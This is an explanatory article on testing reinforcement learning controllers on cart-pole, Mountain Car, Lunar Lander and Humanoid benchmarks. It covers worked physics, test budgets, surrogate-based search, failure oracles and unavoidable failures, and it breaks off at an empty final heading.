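# Testing reinforcement learning controllers on cart-pole and other control benchmarks

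## The control tasks and what a test consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes a system, acts on it and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. A controller that does well on average can still fail from particular starting conditions. Testing here means searching for those conditions after training, or measuring how common they are. Much of the research on this kind of testing uses a few small simulated tasks. The best known is cart-pole, in which a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right along a straight track to keep the pole upright.

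### One failed episode

Suppose the cart stands still at the centre of its track and the pole leans 2.9 degrees to the right. The controller pushes the cart to the right, which is correct because the cart slides under the pole and the lean shrinks. But the controller keeps pushing right, and by the fifth push the pole has swung past vertical. After ten pushes it leans 11.8 degrees to the left. One step later it passes 12 degrees, the most the task allows, and the attempt ends after 0.22 seconds.

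An attempt like this is called an episode, or run, and it lasts from a starting condition until success, failure or a time limit. The policy is the rule that chooses the pushes. Here it is "always push right", which is simple enough that a reader can check the episode with a calculator. A trained policy is usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs an action. Papers also call the policy the agent or the controller. Cart-pole gives a reward of one point per step, including the last, so this episode earned 11 points.

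The tests used a simulator, a program that computes the next position and speed of each part from the current ones, instead of a physical cart. On a physical rig, sensors would measure the cart and pole, software would choose the push, and a motor would deliver it. Engineers call a physical process controlled by software in this way a cyber-physical system.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) defines a test case as an initial configuration of the environment. The tester changes nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. A rule called the oracle determines whether the test passes or fails. In cart-pole, the oracle checks the pole's angle and the cart's position at every step.

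An episode can earn a high reward and still fail the test's oracle. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that ignores stop signs. The car arrives sooner and may collect a higher reward, but it breaks a safety requirement. The paper calls this a functional fault and uses "reward fault" for an episode that merely scores too low. There is some dispute over which of these should count as a failure. In cart-pole, a low score and a fall go together, but the reward is still of little help to a tester. Every successful episode earns the same total, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the score cannot show which of two passes came closer to a fall.

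The test budget is the maximum amount of testing a tester can do. Zolfagharian and colleagues count it in executed episodes, while others count simulator steps or hours. The unit matters because episodes vary in length. The failed episode above used 11 steps and a successful one uses 500, so a budget of 5,000 steps covers ten successful episodes or about 450 failures like that one.

### The cart-pole model

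The standard version of the task is part of Gymnasium, a library of practice environments for reinforcement learning and the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym. The state consists of four numbers, all of which the policy observes: the cart's position $x$, its velocity $\dot x$, the pole's angle $\theta$ from the vertical (positive when it leans right) and its angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The policy has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and must take one of them at every step.

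The physics comes down to two accelerations. With the shorthand

$$a = \frac{F + m_p\,\ell\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}$$

they are

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta}{\ell\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = a - \frac{m_p\,\ell\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta}{M}.$$

Here $F$ is the push, $+10$ newtons to the right or $-10$ to the left. The cart's mass is 1.0 kg and the pole's is $m_p = 0.1$ kg, so the total mass $M$ is 1.1 kg. Half the pole's length is $\ell = 0.5$ m, and gravitational acceleration is $g = 9.8$ m/s². In the numerator of $\ddot\theta$, $g\sin\theta$ is gravity tipping the pole further over, and $a\cos\theta$ is the effect of moving the cart underneath it. The fraction 4/3 comes from a uniform rod's resistance to being swung about one end.

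The simulator then advances time by $\tau = 0.02$ seconds with Euler's method, the simplest way to step such equations. It adds $\tau$ times the velocity to each position and $\tau$ times the acceleration to each velocity, using the values from the start of the step.

These constants agree across several independent sources. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the official documentation, gives the limits, starting range and episode lengths. The masses, force and time step are in the source code. The University of Leoben keeps a copy of that code which replaces the two fixed pushes with a graded one but leaves the constants and equations unchanged. *package fehu*, which ports the Gymnasium equations to OCaml, has the original rule of plus or minus one fixed force. The units come from Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, a teaching page that gives the same values in newtons, kilograms and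 metres.

The failed episode started from $x = 0$, $\dot x = 0$, $\theta = 0.05$ radians and $\dot\theta = 0$, with $F = +10$ throughout. For the opening step, $\sin\theta = 0.04998$ and $\cos\theta = 0.99875$. Since the pole is not yet rotating, $a = 10/1.1 = 9.091$. The numerator of $\ddot\theta$ is $0.490 - 9.080 = -8.590$, the denominator is $0.5 \times (1.3333 - 0.0907) = 0.6213$, and so

$$\ddot\theta = -13.82 \text{ rad/s}^2, \qquad \ddot x = 9.091 + 0.628 = 9.719 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

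Multiplying these by 0.02 gives an angular velocity of −0.276 and a cart velocity of 0.194. The position and the angle do not change, because both old velocities were zero.

At the next step the accelerations are nearly the same (−13.83 and 9.719). Now the angle does move, to $0.05 - 0.02 \times 0.2765 = 0.0445$, while the angular velocity doubles to −0.553. One more step brings the angle to $0.0445 - 0.02 \times 0.553 = 0.0334$ and the angular velocity to −0.831. The same arithmetic, carried on to the end, gives this record:

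| Steps taken | $x$ (m) | $\dot x$ (m/s) | $\theta$ (rad) | $\theta$ (degrees) | $\dot\theta$ (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.0500 | 2.9 | −0.276 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.389 | 0.0445 | 2.5 | −0.553 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.583 | 0.0334 | 1.9 | −0.831 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.973 | −0.0055 | −0.3 | −1.401 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 1.168 | −0.0335 | −1.9 | −1.695 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 1.363 | −0.0674 | −3.9 | −1.998 |
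| 10 | 0.175 | 1.951 | −0.2063 | −11.8 | −2.970 |
| 11 | 0.214 | 2.147 | −0.2657 | −15.2 | −3.317 |

The policy had enough force to turn the pole around, but it did not push left in time. At 12 degrees, gravity accelerates the pole by about 3.3 rad/s², while a push accelerates it by about 14. If the policy had switched to pushing left after six pushes to the right, the pole would have turned around at about 9 degrees. After seven, even pushing left on every step would have let the pole pass 12 degrees on the twelfth step. The pole leaned only 3.9 degrees after the seventh push, so the oracle could not yet register a failure, and a tester looking only at the angle would have seen nothing alarming.

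The same calculation shows why a tester cannot start an episode from just any state. If an episode began in the state after the seventh push, every policy would fail it, and the tester would learn nothing about the policy. Lin and colleagues therefore call a test case valid only if some feasible sequence of actions passes it, and they checked that the most difficult cases in their ranges can be solved.

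An episode ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.2094 radians) either way or the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. The documentation also lists limits of 24 degrees and 4.8 units, but these are the bounds of what the policy can observe, set twice as wide as the failure limits so that the last, failing observation still fits inside them. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, the library's introductory page, distinguishes an episode that has "terminated" because the pole fell from one that the time limit has "truncated", which is the good outcome in cart-pole.

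The time limit is 500 steps (10 simulated seconds) in the current version, CartPole-v1, and 200 steps (4 seconds) in the older CartPole-v0. The registered reward threshold for good performance is 475 points in v1 and 195 in v0. These thresholds are low for testing purposes. In v1, a policy that balanced the pole for all 500 steps in 95 episodes out of 100, but dropped it within a dozen steps in the other five, would still average just over 475.

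Gymnasium draws each of the four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05 by default, and users can change those bounds. Lin and colleagues used wider ranges for the cart, with positions up to 0.9 from the centre and velocities up to 0.3. They kept the pole's angle within 3 degrees and lowered the limit on its angular velocity to about 0.035. Nothing random happens in cart-pole after the start, so if the policy is also deterministic, a test case gives the same result every time and only needs to be run once. For policies or tasks that do involve randomness, Lin and colleagues made results repeatable by running all test cases under one fixed random seed.

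### How pole balancing became a benchmark

In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart. It divided the possible states into compartments and learned separately for each one whether to push the cart left or right. The University of New South Wales page *BOXES*, which covers later versions of the program, calls it one of the first examples of reinforcement learning.

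The form of the cart-pole task in use today goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their learning system had two adaptive elements. They argued that a single element inside a network faces a learning problem at least as difficult as balancing the pole, so an element that could not do this had little hope as part of a network. In a later paper, Barto, Sutton and Watkins showed how a similar learning algorithm fits into the theory of sequential decisions, where each action affects later choices.

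The original reward, which Gymnasium still offers as an option, was also sparser than the present one. It is zero at every step except the one where the pole falls or the cart runs out of track, when it is −1. A learner with that reward gets no feedback until it fails, and then has to work out which of many earlier pushes caused the failure.

The numbers have hardly changed since. Anderson's C program for his 1987 work, hosted by Colorado State University, already has the 1.0 kg cart, the 0.1 kg pole, the 0.02-second step and the limits of 2.4 and 0.2094. Gym's version is based on a C program by Sutton and colleagues, according to its source code. Brownlee's *The Pole Balancing Problem* (2005) calls the task a "pseudo-standard benchmark problem" for designing and testing controllers. Researchers who test policies took up the task from those who train them. In a tally that Lin and colleagues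 took from a review of the testing literature, cart-pole is the most common task, with 12 papers, followed by Mountain Car with 8, Lunar Lander with 7 and Bipedal Walker with 4.

### Mountain Car and the larger tasks

Mountain Car places a car in a valley between two hills, and the car must roll back and forth to build enough momentum to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its state consists of position and velocity, and a test case is defined by their starting values. In the set-up of Lin and colleagues, the starting position lies between −1 and 0 and the starting velocity between −0.05 and 0.05, with the valley floor at −0.52 and the flag at 0.5. Each step subtracts one point, and an episode fails only if the car has not reached the flag after 200 steps. The most difficult start is at rest near the bottom of the valley, close to the middle of both ranges, whereas the difficult starts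 in cart-pole lie at the edges of the allowed ranges, where the cart and pole are already moving or leaning.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft descends towards a landing pad, and the policy fires a main engine and two side engines to slow and steer it. Lin and colleagues define a test case by the horizontal and vertical parts of a force on the lander at the start, each between −1,500 and 1,500. The lander fails if it comes down outside the pad or too fast. They say they use continuous versions of Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, but they list four discrete actions for Lunar Lander and three for Mountain Car. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check their code to see which versions they used.

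In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with four joints must walk without falling. The harder version adds obstacles, and larger obstacles make harder test cases. Episodes differ mainly in the ground, so the number of values in a test case depends on how the tester describes the terrain.

The Humanoid is the largest of these tasks. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies, and simulates a robot with a torso, two arms and two legs. The policy sets the torques at 17 joints and should make the robot walk forward as fast as possible. An episode passes if the robot stays up for 1,000 steps and fails if its torso drops below a set height. Lin and colleagues start the robot from a standing pose plus a small disturbance of 47 values, 24 for positions and 23 for velocities, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

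With ten settings for each value, Mountain Car's 2 values make 100 combinations and cart-pole's 4 make 10,000, and a computer can run all of them. The Humanoid's 47 values make 10^47 combinations, which is too many to run.

### Three aims of testing

A tester may want to find only one failure. That is enough to refute the claim that a policy never fails, and developers can replay and examine the failed run. Testing can stop at the first failure, so the natural measure of success is the number of runs up to and including it.

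Someone who intends to repair a policy, or to decide where it may operate, needs many different failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried to generate as many diverse faulty episodes as possible, then extracted rules from them that describe the conditions under which the agent fails. A thousand failures from almost the same starting condition would be of little use for this, since they may all come from one defect. Testers therefore need to measure how much failures differ, and there is no obvious way to do it. Lin and colleagues measure how widely test cases spread over the allowed ranges. This favors methods that search broadly, but two distant starting conditions can still lead to the same mistake.

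The remaining aim is to estimate the failure rate, the probability that an episode fails when its test case comes from a stated distribution. This takes many more runs. When Lin and colleagues ran their cart-pole policy from 100,000 random starting conditions, 226 episodes failed, a rate of about 0.23 percent. Random testing of the same policy needed only about 490 runs on average to reach a first failure. (How many runs an estimate of given precision needs is a question for statistics.)

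Methods that work well for the other two aims can bias an estimate of the failure rate. Guided testing uses earlier results or prior knowledge to choose the next test case, favouring cases where failure is likely. If 5 of its 100 runs fail, that 5 percent depends on how the cases were chosen as well as on the policy. The tester can estimate the failure rate from these runs only by knowing how strongly the method favoured each case and correcting for it.

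Even with a properly random sample, a failure rate applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. The 0.23 percent rate is for starting positions up to 0.9 from the centre of the track. Gymnasium's default starting positions are within 0.05 of the centre, where the same policy could have a quite different failure rate.

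## What a test run costs, and why cheap benchmarks stand in for costly systems

Lin and colleagues could estimate the failure rate of their cart-pole policy because they could run it 100,000 times. One industrial satellite model takes 84 minutes per run, so 100,000 runs would take one computer 16 years. Researchers often develop test methods on tasks like cart-pole, but justify them by the long run times of systems like the satellite model.

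### Measured costs

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) reports that one run of its satellite model takes 84 minutes on a computer with a 12-core Intel Core i7 processor and 32 GB of memory. The satellite company LuxSpace supplied the model, which is in Simulink, a language in which engineers draw a system as connected blocks and run the drawing as a program. One run covers 24 hours of the satellite's operation, so the simulation goes about 17 times faster than real time. The run takes so long mainly because the episode is long. Sampled every 0.0312 seconds, a day comes to 2.77 million samples, compared with 500 steps in a full cart-pole episode, and each sample takes a little under 2 milliseconds to simulate.

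A drive in DonkeyCar, a simulator in which the policy steers around a track from camera images, takes at most 30 to 36 seconds. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 50 drives and some other computing took 25 to 30 minutes on a workstation with two Nvidia RTX graphics cards and 64 processor cores. They also tested a parking task and the MuJoCo Humanoid. Fifty runs of the quicker of these two took about 2 minutes, or at most 2.4 seconds each, but they do not give a separate time for the Humanoid.

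For cart-pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues report that a whole genetic search took 89 minutes on Google Colab, a cloud computing service, but they give no time per episode. The size of a cart-pole network gives a rough estimate. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a network with hidden layers of 36 and 10 units to balance a pole on a laboratory cart. Each decision takes about 520 multiplications, so a 500-step episode takes about 260,000, plus a few dozen operations per step for the physics. A processor that does a billion operations per second would finish the episode in under a millisecond. Real programs are slower, since running the Python code around the arithmetic usually takes longer than the arithmetic itself.

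A physical trial cannot run faster than real time, and someone has to reset the equipment before the next one. Before each experiment, Xu and Tran had the cart stationary near the centre of the track and slowly raised the pendulum from its resting position. Random testing needed about 490 runs on average to reach a first cart-pole failure. If we assume that a physical trial takes one minute, including setup, that many runs would take about eight hours, and 100,000 would take about 69 days without a break.

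### What makes a run expensive

The cost of a simulated run is the number of steps times the work per step. Long episodes need many steps, as with the satellite, and so do systems in which something happens very fast. Take a quantity that decays at a rate $\lambda$, so that $\dot y = -\lambda y$. Euler's method, the stepping rule in cart-pole, gives

$$y_{n+1} = (1 - \lambda\tau)\,y_n,$$

which shrinks only if the step $\tau$ is shorter than $2/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 10,000 per second, the step has to be under 0.0002 seconds, a hundred times shorter than cart-pole's. This holds even if the tester cares only about slow movements elsewhere in the system. Engineers call such systems stiff. Other stepping rules allow longer steps, but they have to solve a set of equations at each one.

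Contact between bodies adds computation to every step. When a robot walks, the simulator must find which parts touch the ground or each other and compute the forces that stop them from passing through. Camera images add more, because the simulator has to render an image for each decision and the policy has to process it. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) ran a driving policy in the CARLA simulator for only 10 simulated seconds at a time, but each run contained 100 frames.

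Tuning a controller on a real rig also wears out equipment and poses a safety risk, as Xu and Tran note, and they call the cost of running tens of thousands of physical trials potentially prohibitive. Someone may also have to supervise each run, and a failure can damage the rig. Failed runs may therefore be the most expensive ones on hardware, while in cart-pole they take the least computation because the episode ends early.

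### Running many simulations at once

A thousand runs of the satellite model would take one computer 58 days. A hundred computers could finish them in 14 hours, but the total would still be 1,400 machine-hours. Menghi and colleagues ran 17,500 trials of their method on small models in about 15 days, using a cluster with 2,800 processor cores. If every core was busy throughout, the trials took about 42,000 core-days.

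A graphics processor (GPU) does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a small simulated environment together. This can greatly reduce the elapsed time per episode. It does not reduce the number of operations, which may rise because a copy whose episode has ended either idles or needs a restart while the others continue. The run can still cost less if each operation costs less on the GPU. The simulator must be written for such hardware, and a Simulink model can include arbitrary C code that would probably need rewriting first. A GPU does not speed up trials on a physical rig, and running those trials in parallel requires building more rigs.

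Parallel runs also help some test methods more than others. Random testing can start all its runs at once because no test case depends on an earlier result. A guided method uses earlier results to select new cases, so it has to wait for them. Selecting cases in batches allows some runs to happen in parallel, but each selection is then based on less information.

### ARIsTEO: searching a cheap copy of an expensive model

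Menghi and colleagues built ARIsTEO, a method for testing compute-intensive models, meaning those for which a single simulation may take hours. Engineers developed the motivating satellite model by hand, so it contains no policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each test case specifies a temperature curve for each of four components, rather than only a starting condition, and each curve passes through 16 chosen points.

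The main requirement is that the satellite's orientation stays within 2 degrees of its target all day. With $e(t)$ as the pointing error in degrees, the margin of safety is

$$\min_t\,\bigl(2 - e(t)\bigr).$$

A negative margin means the satellite failed, and a small positive one means it nearly failed. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reverse the signs. The margin can rank two passing runs, which the cart-pole reward cannot do. S-Taliro, an existing open-source tool, uses the margin to search for failures by running the real model on one candidate after another.

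ARIsTEO puts a surrogate between the search and the real model:

1. Run the real model once and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recording.
3. Let S-Taliro search the surrogate for a failing input, which can take hundreds of cheap runs.
4. Run that input on the real model. If it fails there too, stop. If it passes, add the new recording to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

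The simplest surrogate they tried predicts each output $y$ from earlier outputs and inputs $u$:

$$y(t) = a_1 y(t-1) + \dots + a_n y(t-n) + b_1 u(t-k) + \dots + b_m u(t-k-m+1) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Here $k$ is a delay and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Fitting means choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimize the mean squared error. One run is enough to start because it supplies 2.77 million samples. Menghi and colleagues compared 35 configurations of the surrogate on five small public models and chose a form with a more flexible description of the noise. That form found violations in 46.4 percent of trials. Another form found them in 52.4 percent but needed more iterations.

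They then wanted to compare ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, and they estimated that the full set of experiments would take around 50 years on the satellite model. So they measured only the cost of an iteration there. ARIsTEO's first iteration took 16,902 seconds on average and later ones 9,865, while S-Taliro took 8,336 seconds per iteration. (That is 139 minutes for an iteration that runs the model once, far more than the 84 minutes given for a simulation, and the paper does not account for the difference.) If ARIsTEO completes $I_A$ iterations in a given time, S-Taliro therefore completes about

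$$I_B = 1.2\,I_A + 0.8.$$

They applied this exchange rate to the five small models, giving S-Taliro 7 iterations against ARIsTEO's 5, and so on up to 19 against 15. Each of the six pairings had 100 repetitions per model. Averaged over the six pairings, the percentage of searches that found a violation was:

| Model | ARIsTEO | S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Smart home, RHB(1) | 6 | 6 |
| Smart home, RHB(2) | 7 | 8 |
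| Automotive, AT | 95 | 8 |
| Automotive, AFC | 100 | 85 |
| Health care, IGC | 31 | 12 |

Overall, ARIsTEO's success rate averaged 48 percent and S-Taliro's 24 percent. The paper reports this as 23.9 percent more violations, but that is a difference in percentage points, and ARIsTEO succeeded about twice as often. Almost three quarters of the gap comes from one model, AT. On IGC, S-Taliro was ahead at the largest budget, by 21 percent to 13. The comparison also favours ARIsTEO somewhat, because its surrogate was chosen as the best of 35 candidates on these same five models.

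The paper also claims a 31.3 percent saving in time, but its rounded averages of 19 and 25 hours give a saving of 24 percent. These hours are estimates, not measurements, calculated from small models' iteration counts using the timings from the satellite.

The experiment on the satellite was much smaller. ARIsTEO found a violation in its first iteration for all six combinations of three requirements and two input ranges, in about four hours each, with two searches per combination. S-Taliro found none in the four combinations it was tested on. It also had four hours per search, which is enough for only about two runs of the model, so its result is weak evidence of how it would do with a week. But ARIsTEO found its violations with only about two real runs as well.

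### Units of a test budget

Menghi and colleagues needed a conversion rate because giving both tools equal time or equal iterations would have been unfair on fast models. Equal time would have favoured S-Taliro, since ARIsTEO would have spent its time fitting surrogates to avoid runs that took almost no time. With equal iterations, ARIsTEO would have had the advantage because its extra computing time would not have counted.

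Other researchers measure test budgets in different units. Pang and colleagues ran their fuzzer, MDPFuzz, for 12 hours after spending 2 hours collecting starting cases. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, re-implemented it and ran 5,000 tests per method, noting that time budgets make results depend on the hardware. Counts of episodes or simulator steps can be compared across machines, but they leave out the computing between episodes. Xu and colleagues count validation runs, 50 per method, which suits a surrogate because the search before each real run isn't counted.

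After each run, MDPFuzz estimates how unusual the sequence of states was, which takes time that a count of tests leaves out. Mazouni and Gotlieb compared it with a version that skips this estimate. With the original code, on three of four tasks, the simpler version took less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. With their own code and 5,000 tests each, the estimate more than doubled the total time on every task except CARLA, where a test takes longer to run than the estimate takes to compute. The overhead therefore matters much more on cart-pole than on a slow driving simulator.

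Which test method performs better can also depend on whether failures are counted per validation run or per hour. On DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues paired one simple surrogate with two ways of choosing test cases. Hill climbing, which alters known failures step by step, found an average of 5.7 new failures per 50 validation runs, and ranking a pool of random candidates found 4.2. The paper does not test whether that difference is more than chance. Hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours because it kept failing to construct valid roads, while ranking took about half an hour, so ranking found more than 40 times as many failures per hour.

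### Cart-pole as a stand-in

Zolfagharian and colleagues chose cart-pole and Mountain Car partly because the simulations are "fast enough to enable large-scale experimentation". Speed matters because most test methods involve chance, so one success may be luck and a fair comparison needs many repetitions. Menghi and colleagues could repeat each comparison 100 times on small models but only twice on the satellite model. Fast runs also let researchers check a method's results against a policy's actual failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran a Lunar Lander policy from 4 million evenly spaced starting conditions to map where it fails, which would be infeasible with a model that takes an hour per run.

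The objection is that a method designed to reduce the number of slow test runs is then tested on a benchmark where runs are fast and reducing them has no value. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might beat their method in simple environments with fast simulations, because it could run many more episodes in the same time. A tester with an hour to test a cart-pole controller may well do best by running random cases the whole time.

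Counting runs instead of hours partly addresses this by treating each cart-pole episode as if it were expensive. A method that finds more failures per run would save money if it had the same advantage on a slow system, but that is much less certain. Menghi and colleagues defend their small models with an index of how the blocks connect, which is between 1.1 and 2.1 for the five models and 1.5 for the satellite. But the small models have 28 to 302 blocks and the satellite has 2,192, and the index does not measure where failures lie or how easily a surrogate can learn them. They call the similarity of results a conjecture, which they did not have the resources to check.

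A quick benchmark could make a surrogate method look better or worse than it would be on the system it was designed for. A surrogate has only four starting values to learn from in cart-pole, compared with 47 in the Humanoid, so success on cart-pole may overstate how well the method works. But Menghi and colleagues suggest that the two smart-home models were hard to approximate partly because their simulations are short. A long run gives a surrogate more data to learn from, so a quick benchmark can also understate how well the method works.

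## What failures look like in classic control tasks

Runs of the small benchmarks take little compute, so researchers can collect hundreds of failures and see which starting conditions lead to them. The same few kinds of failure recur. How many a tester finds depends heavily on the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run failed.

### Falls, drifts and crashes

In cart-pole, the pole falls when the policy corrects a lean too late, as in the episode with steady pushes to the right. The cart can also run off the track while the pole is still up. Near the ends of the track, preventing one failure can cause the other, because a policy must push right to catch a pole falling to the right, even if the cart has no room left on that side. Zolfagharian and colleagues found this pattern among their policy's failures. One rule they extracted predicts failure when an episode includes a state where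 the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly right, but no state where the cart still has room and the pole leans only a little.

A cart can also drift away slowly. To hold a pole at a constant lean $\theta$, the cart has to accelerate at $g\tan\theta$. If the pole leans 0.3 degrees on average, which nobody would notice on a screen, the cart accelerates at 0.051 m/s². Starting at rest in the centre, it reaches the end of the track after

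$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.4}{0.051}} \approx 9.7 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 484 steps. CartPole-v1 runs for 500 steps and would just catch this failure. The older CartPole-v0 stops after 200, when the cart has moved only 0.4 m, and the same policy would pass.

The cart-pole failures that Lin and colleagues collected lie on the left side of the range of starting conditions. Cart-pole physics is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry must come from the policy.

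In Mountain Car, the typical failure is a car that never gains enough momentum and is still in the valley when time runs out. Lin and colleagues found that their policy's failures were concentrated around starts at rest at position −0.3, a little way up the right-hand slope. They had expected the worst start to be at rest near the valley floor. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) slightly altered a Mountain Car policy's observations, choosing each alteration to change the policy's action. Most of the states in which this worked were at the start of the episode or while the car was building momentum.

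A lunar lander fails by hitting the ground too hard, tipping onto its body or missing the pad. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the failures occurred when the initial force pushed the lander down and to the right. Gross and colleagues randomly tested a different, publicly available policy with forces of up to 1,000 in each direction and found it especially unsafe under the same kind of push. Two policies are a small sample, but the agreement suggests that some weaknesses come from the task or the usual training methods.

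Walking robots fail by falling over. In BipedalWalker, both the ground and the initial forces in the robot's joints vary between episodes. The Humanoid's 47 starting values vary only slightly, but Lin and colleagues' robot still fell from 112 of 100,000 random starts. They plotted the failures against the pair of starting values that showed the most clustering, and most failures occurred where one value was high and the other low. But they picked that pair from 1,081 possible pairs, so some of the clustering may be due to chance.

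### How the oracle changes the count

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the oracle into two parts. Running policy $\pi$ on test case $x$ produces a record of states, actions and rewards, and a criterion $TC$ then turns the record into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\text{exec}(x,\pi)).$$

A tester can therefore keep every run and change the number of failures just by replacing $TC$.

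For cart-pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues count a failure only when the cart leaves the track. They treat a falling pole as normal behaviour because only leaving the track can cause damage. Lin and colleagues count either event as a failure. In random tests of Zolfagharian and colleagues' policy, the cart left the track in an average of 1,789 of 5,441 episodes, or 33 percent. The policy kept the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200. With that average, at most 62 percent of episodes could have lasted the full 200 steps, so at least 38 percent ended early, assuming the average comes from similar starts. The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that every episode that ended early did so at step zero, which never happens.

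Lin and colleagues' cart-pole policy failed in only 0.23 percent of random runs under the broader definition. The comparison is weak evidence about the definitions, because the other policy was much worse at the task.

The two groups' Mountain Car oracles hardly overlap. Zolfagharian and colleagues changed the task so that climbing over the left-hand hill is unsafe, and they count a failure when the car crosses the left border, which happened in about 13 percent of their random runs. A car that rolls around in the valley for 200 steps passes this oracle, but Lin and colleagues count that as a failure.

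Lunar Lander has at least three definitions of failure. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, count a failure when the lander's body touches the surface. Gross and colleagues also count flying out of view, and Lin and colleagues require the lander to come down on the pad. A lander that settles gently on its legs beside the pad therefore fails under Lin and colleagues' definition but not under Eniser, Gros and colleagues'.

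### Why the reward is a poor guide

The reward can hide a failure because it was designed for training. In cart-pole, leaving the track carries no penalty beyond the loss of later points. With a limit of 200 steps, a cart that runs off the track at step 190 earns 190 points, far more than the 124 that Zolfagharian and colleagues' policy averaged. They suggest that their policy left the track so often partly because the standard reward does nothing specific to prevent it. A penalty would help, but a driving policy penalized only for collisions could still earn a good score while driving dangerously close to other cars.

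A high average reward can also hide failures. Eniser and colleagues tested a BipedalWalker policy that averaged a reward of 302, slightly more than the 300 given for reaching the end of the course. They still found about 13 avoidable falls per 24-hour test session.

Reward also can't guide a search toward failures in cart-pole, because all passing runs earn the same reward. Many guided methods alter an earlier test case slightly and keep the new version if its reward is lower, assuming that a low reward means the policy came close to failing. In cart-pole, these methods move among similar test cases without direction until they happen to find a failure.

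Lin and colleagues measured how many runs three such methods needed to find a first failure. Besides MDPFuzz, they tested CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar behaviour, and QD, a search that looks for varied behaviour as well as low reward. The averages over 20 searches were:

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
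| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

In cart-pole, all three methods needed more than three times as many runs as random testing. In Lunar Lander, the reward varies between passing runs but misleads the search, because some starts in the middle of the range score poorly without being close to a failure. The reward is a better guide in Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surround the failures and lead MDPFuzz to them.

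But the 96 runs leave out a large preparation cost. Lin and colleagues first gave both fuzzers 2,000 random test cases that the policy had passed. At the measured failure rate, 2,000 random runs of the Mountain Car policy contain about one failure on average, so a tester would often have found one before the fuzzer started. (*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, from 2026, is a study of fuzzers in their own right.)

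One alternative is to search on a margin of safety, like the satellite's pointing error. In cart-pole, the margin could be how close the pole came to 12 degrees and how close the cart came to the end of the track.

### Starts that no policy can survive

Some failures would occur under any policy. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a bad state as one from which every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state. A boundary state is not bad, but an action taken from it can lead to a bad state. The cart-pole episode with steady pushes to the right was in a boundary state after six pushes and in a bad state after seven.

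Bad states are a practical problem because some test methods produce many of them. Eniser and colleagues generated Lunar Lander test cases by letting the lander take up to 25 random actions, which can leave it falling too fast to recover. They searched for solutions to the cases their policy failed and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Unavoidable failures are also common in driving tests. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) found that changes to the driving program under test could have prevented only about half of the failures.

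A simple remedy is to run a second policy from each start where the first one failed. If the second policy passes, the start is solvable and the failure counts. Lin and colleagues published three such policies, which they call oracle agents, so others can check that the failures in cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car were avoidable. Once the second policy exists, the check takes little computation because only failures need another run. For the cart-pole policy, that means 226 extra runs after the first 100,000.

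If the second policy also fails, the start may be impossible or both policies may be bad at it. A tester can try more policies, or search directly for a sequence of actions that succeeds. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* does the latter by trying actions one after another and backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. Starts that remain unsolved should be counted separately, so that the failures confirmed as avoidable give a minimum for the total number of avoidable failures.

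The second run can also be part of the search. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a fuzzer that runs the tested policy and a challenger from the same slightly altered start. If only the tested policy fails, the start is known to be solvable because the challenger succeeded from it.

None of this helps if the simulator itself is wrong, which only tests on real equipment can show.

### Passing a harder case and failing an easier one

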